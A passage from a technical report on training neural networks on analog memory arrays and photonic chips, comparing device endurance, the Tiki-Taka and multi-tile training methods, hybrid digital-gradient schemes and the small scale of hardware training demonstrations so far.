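|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | About 200 | 4 to 50 | 1,000 to 7,100 |
| Upward and downward steps | Uneven | Uneven | Nearly even |
| Stability after writing | Conductance drifts | Small average fall within an hour | Some materials are unstable |
| Endurance | Limited | 10⁶ to 10¹² writes, depending on the source | Limited in principle, since writing moves ions |
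| Manufacture | Mature | Mature, on standard chip processes | Small experimental arrays |

The state counts come from a survey by Li and colleagues. Earlier work they cite found that training needs at least 8 bits, or 256 states, to compete with digital results. Only ECRAM clearly exceeds that threshold, and it is the hardest of the three to manufacture.

With checking, Falcone and colleagues could set 35 separate levels in the IBM array's carefully made ReRAM cells. Without checking, the cells had 22 states on average, with individual cells ranging from 16 to 33. The symmetric point lay 61% of the way down from the top of the range; the ideal is 50%. The random variation between pulses was 90% as large as the average step. If that variation follows a bell curve, about 13% of upward pulses lower the conductance.

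The cells' conductance also drifted after writing. Ten minutes later, neighboring levels overlapped by 9.6% on average. After an hour, conductance had fallen by an average of 0.7 microsiemens, within a working range of 10 to 90 microsiemens. This loss matters less in training than in inference because later weight updates can correct it, although the correction takes more pulses.

ECRAM's advantage is clearest when cells are written without checking the results. *Open-loop analog programmable electrochemical memory array* reports training small networks this way with accuracy comparable to software, thanks to uniform, linear and symmetric cells. It leaves switching speed, faulty cells and compatibility with ordinary chip manufacturing for later work. According to the review *Electrochemical random-access memory*, arrays range from 2 × 2 to 32 × 32 cells, and experimenters selectively operated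 a 5 × 5 section of one 32 × 32 array.

Memory cells differ widely in how fast they can be updated. The ECRAM device in *In Situ Quantization with Memory‐Transistor Transfer Unit Based on Electrochemical Random‐Access Memory* changes reliably over 180 pulses in each direction, but each pulse lasts 2 milliseconds and the upward ones need 10 volts. At that speed, one pulse for each of ten trillion training tokens would take more than 600 years. IBM-type ReRAM has switched with 60-nanosecond pulses, which would cut that to a week. ECRAM can also be fast, since Wu, Xiao and colleagues cite proton-based cells that work in nanoseconds.

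Magnetic memory (MRAM) barely wears out. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes its endurance as unlimited in principle, because writing doesn't move atoms. But an MRAM cell typically has only two stable states.

### Endurance over a ten-trillion-token run

Consider a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens in batches of 10 million. The run has a million optimizer steps, about twice as many as the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run described earlier. The number of writes per cell depends on where the system adds up the gradients:

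- If it adds them up outside the main array, for example in digital memory, and writes once per step, each cell takes 10⁶ writes.
- If it sends a pulsed update into the array for every token, each cell takes up to 10¹³ writes.

Published endurance figures for ReRAM differ by up to a factor of a million. The 2024 roadmap gives more than 10⁶ cycles as realistic, based on convincing statistics. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives a typical value of 10⁷, and *PANTHER* (2019), a design for a ReRAM training chip, assumes 10⁹ as a conservative figure. *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* (2017) cites tantalum-oxide cells that reached 10¹².

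| Endurance per cell | Training runs at one write per step | Share of one run at one write per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1 | 0.00001% |
| 10⁷ | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 10⁹ | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10¹² | 1,000,000 | 10% |

Most of these figures allow one write per step, but none allows one write per token. *ARAS* (2024) cites research suggesting a potential of 10¹⁵ writes, but as a long-term goal, and notes that makers of current commercial ReRAM storage chips design them mainly for one or a few writes. Because a large array needs nearly all its cells to last, the lower figures, which describe what many cells can do, are a safer guide than the records.

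The count of 10¹³ is an upper limit, because most tokens don't make the pulses at a given cell coincide. If one token in a hundred does, the total is 10¹¹, which the best research cells can survive. Dividing the tokens among a hundred copies of the model would also cut the count per cell a hundredfold. But the copies' weights would then diverge, and synchronizing them takes more writes.

Small steps may also cause less wear than full switches between the lowest and highest conductance. *PANTHER* assumes that wear is proportional to the size of the change. With an average change of 5% per batch, it estimates that a chip would last about six years while training a thousand image networks a year. By the same rule, a million writes of that size would cause as much wear as 50,000 full switches. Both figures depend on the assumption about wear, which *PANTHER* does not test on cells that have been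 through a long training run.

Checking each write raises the pulse count further. At the IBM array's average of 11 pulses per write, a million checked writes take 11 million pulses, and at 89 pulses per write they take 89 million. The real numbers could be lower, because a cell in training usually starts close to its target. A buyer should still ask whether a maker's endurance figure refers to single pulses, completed writes or full switches.

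Some photonic chips face the same limit. Those that hold their weights in phase-change materials also have to rearrange atoms at each write.

### Tiki-Taka: collecting gradients in a second array

Researchers at IBM developed a family of training methods that work around uneven cells. They named it Tiki-Taka, after the Spanish national football team's style of many short passes. The basic version gives each weight array W an auxiliary array A of the same size:

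1. W performs the forward and backward passes.
2. The pulse trains for the inputs and errors go to A, which builds up a record of recent gradients.
3. At intervals, the controller reads one row of A and sends matching pulses to the same row of W. Over time it works through all the rows.

When W holds the best weights, the gradients average to zero, so A should hold zeros. If the symmetric point of every cell in A also counts as zero, the drift helps by pulling A toward those zeros. W receives pulses only from what A has accumulated, so much of the noise from single examples never reaches W.

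Wu, Xiao and colleagues prove that under these conditions, and assuming a loss with a single minimum, the part of the error floor caused by asymmetry disappears. They also simulated fine-tuning the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes. Accuracy was 69.0% with plain analog gradient descent, 76.2% with Tiki-Taka and 81.1% with digital training. On the larger ResNet-50, Tiki-Taka improved on plain analog gradient descent by less than one percentage point, from 79.9% to 80.8%, while digital training reached 84.0%.

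The condition about zero is hard to meet because every cell has a different symmetric point. The usual procedure, called zero-shifting, sends alternating upward and downward pulses until a cell stops drifting. It then stores that conductance in a reference array, and the chip subtracts it at every reading. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking*, simulated this on a 512 × 512 array and needed more than 2,000 pulses to reduce the error in the average symmetric point to 1%. They also prove that the number of pulses is inversely proportional to the step size, so cells with finer steps, which are better for training, take longer to calibrate.

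Tiki-Taka can make results worse when the reference is wrong. In a simulation, Wu, Xiao and colleagues moved the symmetric point away from zero by 10% to 30% of the distance to the edge of the cell's range. Tiki-Taka's results deteriorated sharply and became worse than those of plain analog gradient descent. Array A drifted toward a value that the controller treated as a gradient, and passed this false signal on to W.

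Cells can also be too symmetric for Tiki-Taka. In simulations for the MIT thesis *Analog On-chip Training and Inference with Non-volatile Memory Devices*, Lee (2025) found that Tiki-Taka helped only if the cells pulled strongly enough toward their symmetric points, and that it could reduce performance if the pull was weaker. Nearly symmetric ECRAM cells may therefore be a poor match for basic Tiki-Taka, even though they suit plain gradient descent best.

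### Later versions of Tiki-Taka

The first version needs about 1,000 states, according to Lee, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array*. The second, TTv2, needs only tens. It adds the readings from A to a digital matrix H, which has one entry per weight. The controller sends a single pulse to W only when an entry passes a threshold, and then resets that entry. Random errors in A mostly cancel in H before they can reach the weights.

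TTv2 still depends on accurate references. In *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* (2024), Rasch, Carta and colleagues found in simulations that reference errors of a few percent significantly reduced accuracy. They proposed two remedies.

Chopped TTv2 regularly reverses the sign of the gradients going into A and reverses it back when reading A. Suppose the true signal is g and the wrong reference adds an error o. The reading is g + o in one period and −g + o in the next, and the second becomes g − o when its sign is reversed back. Adding the two gives 2g, so the error cancels. The method tolerates reference errors of up to about 25%, though large ones slow learning.

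The other method, analog gradient accumulation with dynamic reference (AGAD), also reverses signs. It keeps a running average of recent readings from A in digital memory and compares new readings with that average, so it needs neither the reference array nor the calibration before training. According to Rasch and colleagues, AGAD works with both symmetric and asymmetric cells, so it would also suit ECRAM.

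Falcone and colleagues tested AGAD on two tiny networks, in simulations based on the measured behavior of their 32 cells. A network with 235,000 weights reached 96.9% accuracy on MNIST, against 98.3% for digital training. Making the simulated cells symmetric on average raised accuracy to 97.6%, while adding states or reducing noise helped less. A text network with 79,000 weights, trained on *War and Peace*, came within about 0.7% of the digital result on the standard measure of prediction quality.

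Accuracy still falls short for larger networks, according to Tayfun Gokmen, who leads the work described in IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips*. "We still don't understand why we have that gap," he says.

Hardware tests are at an earlier stage. Lee and colleagues report the first use of AGAD on a physical ReRAM array, with four transistors per cell to keep pulses away from neighboring cells. The updates went in the right direction despite uneven cells and wrong references. In the array-level test, the array moved a set of weights to given target values with a loss of 0.005. This tests the update mechanism, but a network learning from data must also produce its own errors and gradients. The extra transistors make each cell about four times as large as a single-transistor cell.

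All these methods lose accuracy when cells have very few states. Xiao and colleagues simulated cells with four or five states, strong noise and large differences between cells. They compared TTv2 and AGAD with their own method, E-RIDER, which estimates the symmetric points during training. With nearly correct references, a small network on MNIST reached 75.2% accuracy with TTv2, 90.8% with AGAD and 93.8% with E-RIDER. With large reference errors, accuracy fell to 67.1%, 86.5% and 88.0%. Such networks reach about 99% when trained digitally.

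### Spreading each weight over several arrays

Li and colleagues accept that each cell has few states and combine several coarse cells into one fine weight. In their simulations, a small network trained with the first version of Tiki-Taka failed to learn even MNIST when cells had 20 states or fewer. ReRAM cells typically fall in that range, with about 4 bits, or 16 states, in practice.

Their method, multi-tile residual learning, works somewhat like decimal places. Each array, or tile, counts for a fixed fraction γ of the one before it:

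weight = W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + …

With ten states and γ = 0.1, W₀ sets roughly the first digit, W₁ the second and W₂ the third. In the simulations, γ worked best near one divided by the number of states, where the full range of one tile covers about one step of the tile before it.

The gradient pulses go to the last and finest tile. After a set number of updates, the controller uses that tile's contents to adjust the next coarser tile. After a longer interval, it uses that coarser tile to adjust the one above it, and so on. If the first tile alone would stop at an error E, the second is trained to compensate for it. The second tile has the same faults and also misses its target by E, but its error counts for only γE in the combined weight. Li and colleagues prove that the bound on the remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of tiles, again for a loss with a single minimum.

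The table shows simulated accuracies in percent, using the best result among the tile counts tested. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The last column is for a hybrid method that computes gradients digitally.

| Test | States per cell | First Tiki-Taka | TTv2 | Several tiles | Digital gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 78.7 | 95.4 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
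| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 10.0 | 47.5 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 11.7 | 87.4 | 92.0 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 69.6 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 26.7 | 65.2 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-100, more layers analog | 80 | 1.3 | 34.8 | 50.8 | 58.1 |

With four states per memory cell, the first version of Tiki-Taka does no better than guessing on Fashion-MNIST. Adding tiles recovers most of the lost accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 it makes an otherwise failed network usable. The digital-gradient method is still the most accurate in every row of the table.

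The last row is the most worrying for training large models. In the other CIFAR tests, the early layers of the network remained digital. When Li and colleagues moved another group of layers to analog arrays, their method's accuracy fell to 50.8%, even though the cells had five times as many states as in the row above. They attribute the drop to errors that accumulate from layer to layer, and a large language model has dozens of layers.

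Li and colleagues also trained a small transformer with 10.65 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using four tiles of four-state cells. Its loss was 2.60, slightly better than 2.61 for TTv2 and 2.72 for digital gradients. A loss of 2.60 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely characters. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary digital training run, so it shows how the analog methods rank but not how far they fall short of ordinary digital training. This test included imperfect converters, whereas the image tests assumed nearly ideal ones.

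Li and colleagues estimate that ten tiles need about five times the chip area of TTv2, although manufacturers could stack them. Each tile also adds to the energy used in the forward and backward passes. With eight or more tiles that share no converters, the method uses more energy than the digital-gradient hybrid.

Tiki-Taka collects the gradients in array A, and multi-tile residual learning collects them in its finest tile. The cells there receive pulses from every training example, so the limit of 10¹³ writes still applies to them in full. The arrays that hold the main part of each weight change much less often and would probably last longer.

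## Checking how much of a hybrid training system stays digital

In the image tests that Li and colleagues simulated, the most accurate way to train on coarse memory cells was to compute the weight gradients digitally and leave only the multiplications by W to the array. This hybrid scheme also wears the cells less, because it does not send them pulses for individual training examples. Its drawback is that much of the training system remains an ordinary digital computer.

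### How the hybrid scheme works

The crossbar array computes the forward product Wx and the transposed product Wᵀδ. Digital circuits form the outer products, sum them over the batch and run the optimizer. For each weight, digital memory holds a remainder, the accumulated update that is still too small to write to the cell. When the remainder exceeds one write step, the controller pulses the cell and subtracts that step from the remainder.

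*Mixed-precision training of deep neural networks using computational memory* (2017) proposed this division of labor and tested it in a simulation of phase-change memory (PCM), where a two-layer network reached 97.40% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits. Li and colleagues credit the method to *Mixed-precision in-memory computing* (Le Gallo and colleagues, 2018). Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues at IBM's Zurich laboratory then trained a network of 198,760 weights on a real PCM chip, as described in *Mixed-precision deep learning based on computational memory* (2020). PCM conductance rises gradually but falls abruptly, so they stored each weight as the difference between two cells and pulsed one cell to raise the weight and the other to lower it. The network reached 97.73% accuracy, against 98.30% in software. Training took less than a thousandth as many weight changes as updating every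 weight after every image.

During training, the chip stored the weights and received the pulses, but the experimenters read out the conductances and did the multiplications in software. A separate check in which the read voltages followed the actual inputs and errors gave nearly identical results.

The scheme also works with any optimizer and batch size, whereas pulsing each example's outer product straight into the array restricts training to plain gradient descent. An image generator that Nandakumar and colleagues studied needed this flexibility, because it converged only with batches of 100 and momentum (a running average of past gradients), even in 32-bit digital training.

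They also estimated the energy per training image from circuit designs. Their low-precision digital comparison uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit signals.

| Stage | Low-precision digital design | Hybrid design |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1,780 nanojoules | 16.2 |
| Backward pass | 16 | 4.9 |
| Weight update | 76 | 62.0 |
| Total | about 1,870 | 83.1 |

The hybrid design uses about 23 times less energy overall, but nearly all of the saving is in the forward pass. The update stage hardly improves, so its share of the total rises from 4% to 75%. Even the 75% share depends on rounding x and δ to 3 bits before multiplying them, which left fewer than 1% of the entries in each update nonzero and let the digital circuits skip the rest. Digit recognition tolerates this rounding, but language models may not, since training went badly when Wu and colleagues rounded the gradients of a small transformer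 to 8 bits.

### Adapting the scheme to transformers

Wu and colleagues simulated the hybrid scheme on transformers and found that the 2020 version doesn't work for them. Their version changes how weights map to conductances, how the optimizer's updates reach the cells, and how the converters' ranges are set.

The change to the weights deals with wide layers. A sum over more inputs grows larger, so designers start wide layers with smaller weights, in proportion to 1/√D for a layer with D inputs. If the chip stored these small numbers directly as conductances, they would crowd into a few write steps near the middle of the cell's range. Wu and colleagues instead spread the conductances over the same share of the range in every layer, and multiply the results by a fixed scale s:

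weight = s × (conductance − reference conductance)

In a layer with 768 inputs, the initial weights have a typical size of 0.02. Suppose the cell's range runs from −1 to 1 in 1,000 steps of 0.002, and the typical conductance should lie a third of the way from zero to the edge. Then s, the factor that converts conductance to weight, is 0.06, and one pulse changes the weight by 0.06 × 0.002, or 0.00012.

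At each optimizer step, the digital side adds the requested change ΔW to the remainder H, works out how many whole pulses N it now contains, and takes those pulses out again:

H ← H + ΔW

N = H / (s × Δw_min), cut off to a whole number

H ← H − N × s × Δw_min

If the remainder is 0.00010 and the next update adds 0.00005, the total is 0.00015, or 1.25 steps of 0.00012. The controller sends one pulse and carries over the remaining 0.00003. The remainder matters most late in training, when updates are smallest. In these simulations the learning rate fell from 0.0006 to 0.00006, and an AdamW update is typically no larger than the learning rate. A single update could therefore move a weight by up to about five steps at the peak learning rate, but only by about half a step at the end.

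The controller subtracts the intended change without measuring the cell's actual change. Training corrects some of the difference because the next forward pass uses the actual conductances, so the next gradient reflects them. Fewer, larger transfers still help. In a one-step test on a batch of 128 examples, splitting the batch into smaller groups and pulsing the array after each group increased the update error.

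Signals change during training, so the system has to keep them within the converters' ranges. As in Lightmatter's processor, digital circuits scale each input vector by its largest entry, here to fill the range of the digital-to-analog converter (DAC). The analog-to-digital converter (ADC) is harder to adjust because the array has already summed the current that reaches it. Wu and colleagues therefore set its range in advance, in proportion to √D. If an output still exceeds the range, the chip halves the input and repeats the whole multiplication.

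The table gives the final losses on web text. All three analog columns use digital weight gradients.

| Parameters | Analog, plain gradient descent | Analog, AdamW | Analog, full recipe | Digital AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 million | 10.77 | 10.60 | 6.61 | 6.35 |
| 16.0 million | 10.85 | 10.56 | 5.62 | 5.30 |
| 29.9 million | 10.83 | 10.74 | 4.87 | 4.55 |

A model that guesses evenly among the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary has a loss of 10.82. The 2020 scheme with plain gradient descent therefore learned essentially nothing, and a better optimizer alone barely helped. Wu and colleagues attribute a major part of the improvement to aligning the converters and the rest to the new mapping of weights. In their account, training needs digital gradients, but those alone are far from enough.

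### The scaling result and the remaining gap

With the full recipe, Wu and colleagues trained five models of 6.8 to 123.6 million parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 2.5 billion tokens for the largest. They fitted the loss L as a power of the number of parameters N:

analog: L ∝ N^−0.231

digital: L ∝ N^−0.238

By these fits, doubling the model and its data lowers the loss by 14.8% in analog training and 15.2% in digital training. The analog loss was higher at every size. At 29.9 million parameters the gap was 0.32. The analog model was as uncertain there as if it were choosing among 130 equally likely tokens, and the digital model as if it were choosing among 95. By the analog fit, an analog model would have to be about a third larger to match the digital model's loss. This would take about 1.8 times the computation, because the training data grows with the model.

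That penalty is considerable, but not prohibitive if the arrays save enough energy. Whether it stays constant at larger model sizes is unknown. Taken literally, the two exponents imply that the ratio between the losses grows by another 5% when models are a thousand times larger. But each fit rests on five runs with a single random seed, and the formula omits the loss that even a perfect model would have. Wu and colleagues call the fits preliminary.

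Their smaller experiments, on character-by-character Shakespeare, help explain the gap. An eight-layer transformer reached a loss of 1.842 digitally and 1.890 with the full analog recipe. With perfect simulated converters and array reads, the analog loss fell to 1.848, so most of the gap in that test came from reading the array, and little from writing to it. The ADCs matter more than the DACs. In a two-layer model, the loss was 2.33 with 8-bit ADCs and 3.53 with 4-bit ADCs, while cutting the DACs to as few as 4 bits never raised it above 2.53.

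The choice of cell also matters, because digital gradients do not make up for poor cells, even on a small language task. In an eight-layer test of different cell models, two types of ECRAM reached losses of 1.86 and 1.88. ReRAM reached 2.04 with 21 states and 2.27 with four, and PCM reached 2.79.

All of these results come from simulation. The scaling runs used a model of lithium ECRAM based on measurements, with 16-bit DACs and 9-bit ADCs, but Wu and colleagues did not count the converters' energy, area or time. The simulation also did not limit array size. It treated the 50,257-by-768 matrix that links the largest model to its vocabulary as a single array, whereas the largest ECRAM arrays described earlier measure 32 by 32 cells. A real machine would have to split that matrix into many tiles and convert the output of each one. Wu and colleagues therefore claim that the method can work,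 but not that it would save energy.

### Why a third of the arithmetic stays digital

Of the roughly 6 operations per parameter per token in training, a hybrid system moves the 4 that use W into the array. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens, that leaves

digital operations ≈ 2PD, out of a total of 6PD

Even if the arrays did their share instantly and used no energy, the digital part would still have to do a third of the work. It would need to be at least a third the size of a fully digital cluster that finishes the same run in the same time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining was estimated earlier at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, of which about 3.2 × 10²⁴ would remain digital.

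Other digital work lowers the saving. Wu and colleagues left attention out of the arrays because it multiplies pairs of vectors that both change with every input. By their formula for computation, attention is 13% of the work in their largest model. Attention and the weight gradients together bring the digital share to 42%, which limits the reduction to about 2.4-fold. Layers that need high precision would raise the digital share further. NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe kept about 15% of the linear layers in 16 bits. A hybrid that kept the same share of the matrix work out of its arrays would have a digital share of 43% before counting attention.

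Recomputing activations, a common practice, shifts the limit the other way. If a system recomputes all of them, the arrays could take over 6 of the 8 operations per parameter per token. The digital part could then be a quarter the size of a digital cluster that also recomputes all its activations. Doing the gradient products in 4 bits would reduce the hardware needed for the digital part, but it would also reduce the hardware needed for a fully digital cluster.

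To get its digital share below a third, a hybrid system must either compute the gradients in the array or skip most of the gradient arithmetic, as the 3-bit design of Nandakumar and colleagues does. Computing the gradients in the array involves pulsed updates, which reduce accuracy and wear the devices. Nobody has shown that either approach works for a large language model.

The hybrid scheme is also slow. For an array of 512 by 512 cells, Li and colleagues estimate that it takes about 3,020 nanoseconds per training example to update the weights, against 31 to 96 nanoseconds for methods that update inside the array. Each read of the array takes 40 nanoseconds, so with the modest digital processor they assume, the array would be idle most of the time. A forward and a backward read together take 80 nanoseconds. To compute the gradient in that time, the processor would have to perform 6.6 trillion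 operations per second for this one array of 262,144 weights.

### The memory that stays digital

The hybrid scheme saves very little optimizer memory. Digital training with AdamW keeps four high-precision numbers per weight: the master weight, the gradient summed over the batch, and two running averages. In a hybrid, the remainder replaces the master weight and the other three stay. At 32 bits each, the four numbers would take up 8.8 terabytes for a model with the 552 billion weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The array replaces only the low-precision working copy, which takes up about 0.55 terabytes at 8 bits per weight. The remainder might need fewer than 32 bits, since it never has to hold more than one write step.

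Li and colleagues compared how much digital storage different methods need for ResNet-18, an image network. The hybrid scheme needed 17 megabytes with plain gradient descent, while methods that update inside the array needed as little as 50 kilobytes.

A hybrid system also has no exact digital copy of its weights. Each weight is the value stored in the cell plus the remainder, and the stored value can't be known without reading the cell. This complicates some routine operations. Wu and colleagues switched off weight decay, which depends on the current weight, because applying it directly to the array's weights would have meant reading and rewriting the cells. Saving the model requires reading every cell. If several copies of the model train in parallel, the same pulses will change their cells by different amounts, so the copies will drift apart unless the system reads and corrects them.

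### A memory cell for both training and inference

Designers can shrink the digital part by building its memory from the same material as the analog cells. Martemucci, Rummens and colleagues did this in *A ferroelectric–memristor memory for both training and inference* (Nature Electronics, 2025). C2N, a French nanoscience laboratory that took part, suggests uses in vehicles, medical sensors and industrial systems that adapt to new data without relying on the cloud.

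The device is a thin layer of silicon-doped hafnium oxide between two metal electrodes. According to the review *Resistive switching memristors*, the layer first acts as a ferroelectric capacitor, which stores a bit in the direction of its electric polarization. A one-time treatment called forming turns the device into a memristor, a cell whose resistance can represent a weight. Ferroelectric capacitors generally switch more uniformly than the filaments in ReRAM and wear out more slowly, so they suit numbers that change often.

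According to Wu and colleagues, the design stores a 10-bit version of each weight in ferroelectric capacitors and updates it frequently. It periodically copies the sign and the three highest bits to a pair of memristors, which do the multiplying. This is a variant of the hybrid scheme, in which small changes accumulate in durable memory and only coarse ones reach the analog cells. At one capacitor per bit, each weight takes ten capacitors and two memristors.

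The researchers measured transfers between the two kinds of cell on real devices but simulated the network training. The largest network trained in full had 187,800 weights and classified small pictures of clothing. For MobileNet-V2, a bigger image network, they froze most of the layers and trained only a final classifier of at most 256,000 weights. The cell provides a place to keep the accumulated weight, but the outer products still have to be computed, and ten bits are well short of the 32 that large training runs use for master weights.

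### Questions to ask about a hybrid trainer

A claim that a chip "trains in memory" may refer to any part of this scheme. Anyone who asks which part is meant can compare the answer with some figures from published results.

| Question | Reference point |
|---|---|
| Did the arrays do the multiplications during training, or did software do them with weights read from the cells? | Software did them in the 2020 PCM experiment |
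| What share of the arithmetic runs in the arrays? | At most 67% of the matrix products with digital gradients; about 58% of all counted operations in the largest simulated transformer |
| How many high-precision numbers per weight does the system keep, and where? | Four with AdamW, all in digital memory |
| How much energy does a complete training step take, with the update included? | The update took 75% in the 2020 design |
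| Which digital system does the maker compare it with? | The 2020 design used 173 times less energy than a 32-bit digital design, but 23 times less than a low-precision one |
| How much higher is the loss than in a digital run on the same data? | 0.32 higher at 29.9 million parameters, in simulation |
| Could the system's digital processors train the model without the arrays? | If arithmetic is the only limit and gradients are digital, yes, in about three times the time |

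## Judging the scale of training shown on analog and photonic hardware

The transformers that Wu and colleagues trained with the hybrid scheme existed only in a simulator. Physical chips have trained networks too, in what engineers call in-situ training, meaning that the chip itself takes part in computing or applying the updates. Those networks are much smaller, and a computer often does more of the work than a paper's title suggests. Four questions help to sort the claims:

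1. Did the researchers build the chip or simulate it? Many simulations use measurements from real cells, which makes them more realistic but doesn't turn them into hardware results.
2. Did training start from scratch, or from a network that a digital computer had already trained? Adapting a trained network to a new task, called transfer learning, usually takes far less training.
3. How many weights did the hardware hold at one time? A small chip can run a large network by loading it piece by piece.
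4. Which steps did a computer do? The usual ones are the nonlinear functions, the loss, the weight gradients and the optimizer step.

It can be hard to tell whether a paper reports training on a physical chip or in a simulation. In *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training*, Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal (2026) describe an optical network for reading handwritten digits. They call it "one of the largest photonic CNN chips to date" (a CNN is a type of network for images), with 1,796 adjustable weights, but it was simulated in software. They trained a digital model to 97.45% accuracy, transferred its settings to the simulated optical network and tuned them "in situ", which gave 94.49%. The light losses, manufacturing errors and heat leakage that the tuning corrected were also simulated.

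### Photonic chips that measure their own gradients

Pai, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks*, built a silicon chip that holds a 4 × 4 matrix in a mesh of interferometers. Training adjusts its phase shifters, tiny heaters that delay the light on one path. Each training example takes three measurements:

1. Light carrying the input passes forward through the mesh, and an infrared camera records the power at every phase shifter.
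2. Light carrying the error passes backward through the same mesh, and the camera records the power again.
3. The researchers send in a combination of the two signals and record the power a third time.

Subtracting the first two powers from the third and halving the result gives the gradient. Suppose that at one phase shifter the input light has amplitude 3, the error light has amplitude 2, and the two are in step. Power is the square of amplitude, so the camera records 9 for the input light, 4 for the error light and 25 for both together. Half of 25 − 9 − 4 is 6, the product of the two amplitudes. Gradients are made of such products of signal and error, and interference produces them at every phase shifter at once.

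Pai and colleagues trained a three-layer network to separate two classes of points, using 200 for training and 50 for testing. They reprogrammed one mesh for each layer. The network classified 96% of the test points correctly on one dataset and 94% on another, where errors in measuring the light's phase held training back. Accuracy on the second dataset rose to 98% when they used phases from a digital model instead. A computer applied the nonlinear functions, subtracted the powers, ran the optimizer and tested accuracy. A larger version for handwritten digits, with 64 inputs, existed only in simulation. In Laser Focus World's *Photonic neural network chip makes calculations a breeze*, Pai explains that larger networks will need better control of the chip, because the heaters are slow, use a lot of energy and disturb their neighbors.

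In *Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks* (2024), Xue, Zhou and colleagues trained networks with millions of parameters without a backward path. They used a symmetry in how light travels to send the error forward through the optics. The largest of these networks used free-space optics, where a parameter is a pixel of a device that shapes a light beam, while integrated photonic chips hold far fewer parameters.

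In *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training*, Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim (2025) of Nokia Bell Labs put the hidden layer's nonlinear functions on the chip as well. Their network has two inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output, for a total of 24 weights (16 + 8). A light attenuator driven through an amplifier implements the nonlinear function, which passes positive values and blocks negative ones. With the amplifier turned up, the same kind of circuit produces a step, which is the slope of that function and is needed for backpropagation. A separate backward path, built from nominally identical devices, computes the errors.

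The chip matched an ideal digital model on two small classification tasks, despite variation among its components. In-situ training is attractive mainly because the gradients reflect the chip as built, including its faults. In the 2025 preprint, a microcontroller computes the final nonlinear function and the loss, although *Integrated Photonic Neural Network with On-Chip Backpropagation Training*, a 2026 blog summary of the published work, says "No digital babysitter required". Ashtiani and colleagues call a photonic processor that could compete with graphics chips "a distant goal" and see more promise in tasks where the signal is already light, such as correcting distortion in optical fibers.

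In *Fully analog end-to-end online training*, Guo, Aadhi and colleagues (2025) trained a network without a backward pass by randomly nudging its weights and measuring how the loss changed. The network in their experiment had two inputs and two weights. It classified points separated by a straight line with over 90% accuracy, and reached just over 80% when one class filled a band between two parallel lines. For the band, a programmable digital chip supplied the nonlinear function. The largest network they tested had 210 weights and was simulated.

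The optics in this experiment handled a billion symbols per second, but training was much slower. In a test where the researchers kept rotating the boundary, 200 passes over 2,000 points took 800 seconds, or 4 seconds per pass. At one symbol per point, the optics need 2 microseconds for 2,000 points, so almost all the time went into steps outside the optics. The system recovered from most rotations within about 20 seconds, which could be useful in a sensor whose surroundings change. The Nature Communications version has a new title, which begins *Analog end-to-end adaptive training* and drops the word "fully".

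The table sets these chips beside the one that Ren and colleagues built. All four trained from scratch.

| Chip | Weights on the chip | What it trained on | Steps outside the optics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pai and colleagues | One 4 × 4 matrix for all three layers | 200 points in two classes | Nonlinear functions, gradient subtraction, optimizer |
| Ashtiani and colleagues | 24 in the forward path | Two tasks with two inputs each | Last nonlinear function, loss |
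| Guo and colleagues | 2 | Points on either side of a line, or inside and outside a band | Nonlinear function for the band |
| Ren and colleagues | 256 | 200 points in two classes | Assembling gradients, resetting weights |

### Training and inference on the same photonic chip

Ren and colleagues used the same 256 weight elements for training and inference on their 16 × 16 chip, ZEN-2, so the chip is a good test of how the two compare.

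The training task was a noisy version of XOR, a standard exercise in which a point belongs to one class if exactly one of its two inputs is high. No straight line separates the classes, so the network needs two layers with a nonlinear function between them. ZEN-2 computed that function optically too, by sending positive and negative values through separate branches. After 80 passes over the 200 points, the network classified 94% of them correctly.

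That run was tiny. It processed 16,000 examples. At 6 operations per weight per example, it would have taken about 25 million operations even if every example used all 256 weights.

For inference, the researchers used BERT-mini, a small language model, to sort news articles into four subjects. The digital version was right 93.0% of the time, and the version that ran its matrix multiplications on ZEN-2 was right 90.5% of the time. The scores for the four subjects are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 test articles per subject. If so, the two versions differ by only five articles out of 200, which is too few to tell whether the optics made the model worse.

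The standard BERT-mini has about 3.1 million weights in the main matrices of its four layers. ZEN-2 holds 256 weights at a time, so the researchers cut the matrices into more than 12,000 tiles of 16 × 16 weights and loaded them one after another. Running the model on one token takes about 6.3 million operations, so inference on four tokens takes about as much arithmetic as the whole XOR training run.

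Loading tiles works for inference because many inputs can pass through each tile before the next tile is loaded. The chip also stayed precise with reuse, averaging 9.84 effective bits over 60 repetitions of the same matrix operation and still reaching 9.64 at the end. To train BERT-mini this way, the system would have to load every tile for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, keep all the activations in electronic memory, then update the weights and start over. The XOR experiment did not test that cycle on a network larger than the chip.

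Ren and colleagues give ZEN-2 a peak rate of 51.2 trillion operations per second. They calculated this from the speed of the input modulators, without including the time to load tiles. They also counted the two wavelengths separately, although the chip needs both to make one signed product, so the rate for signed products is half as high.

### A billion-parameter transformer and one optical operation

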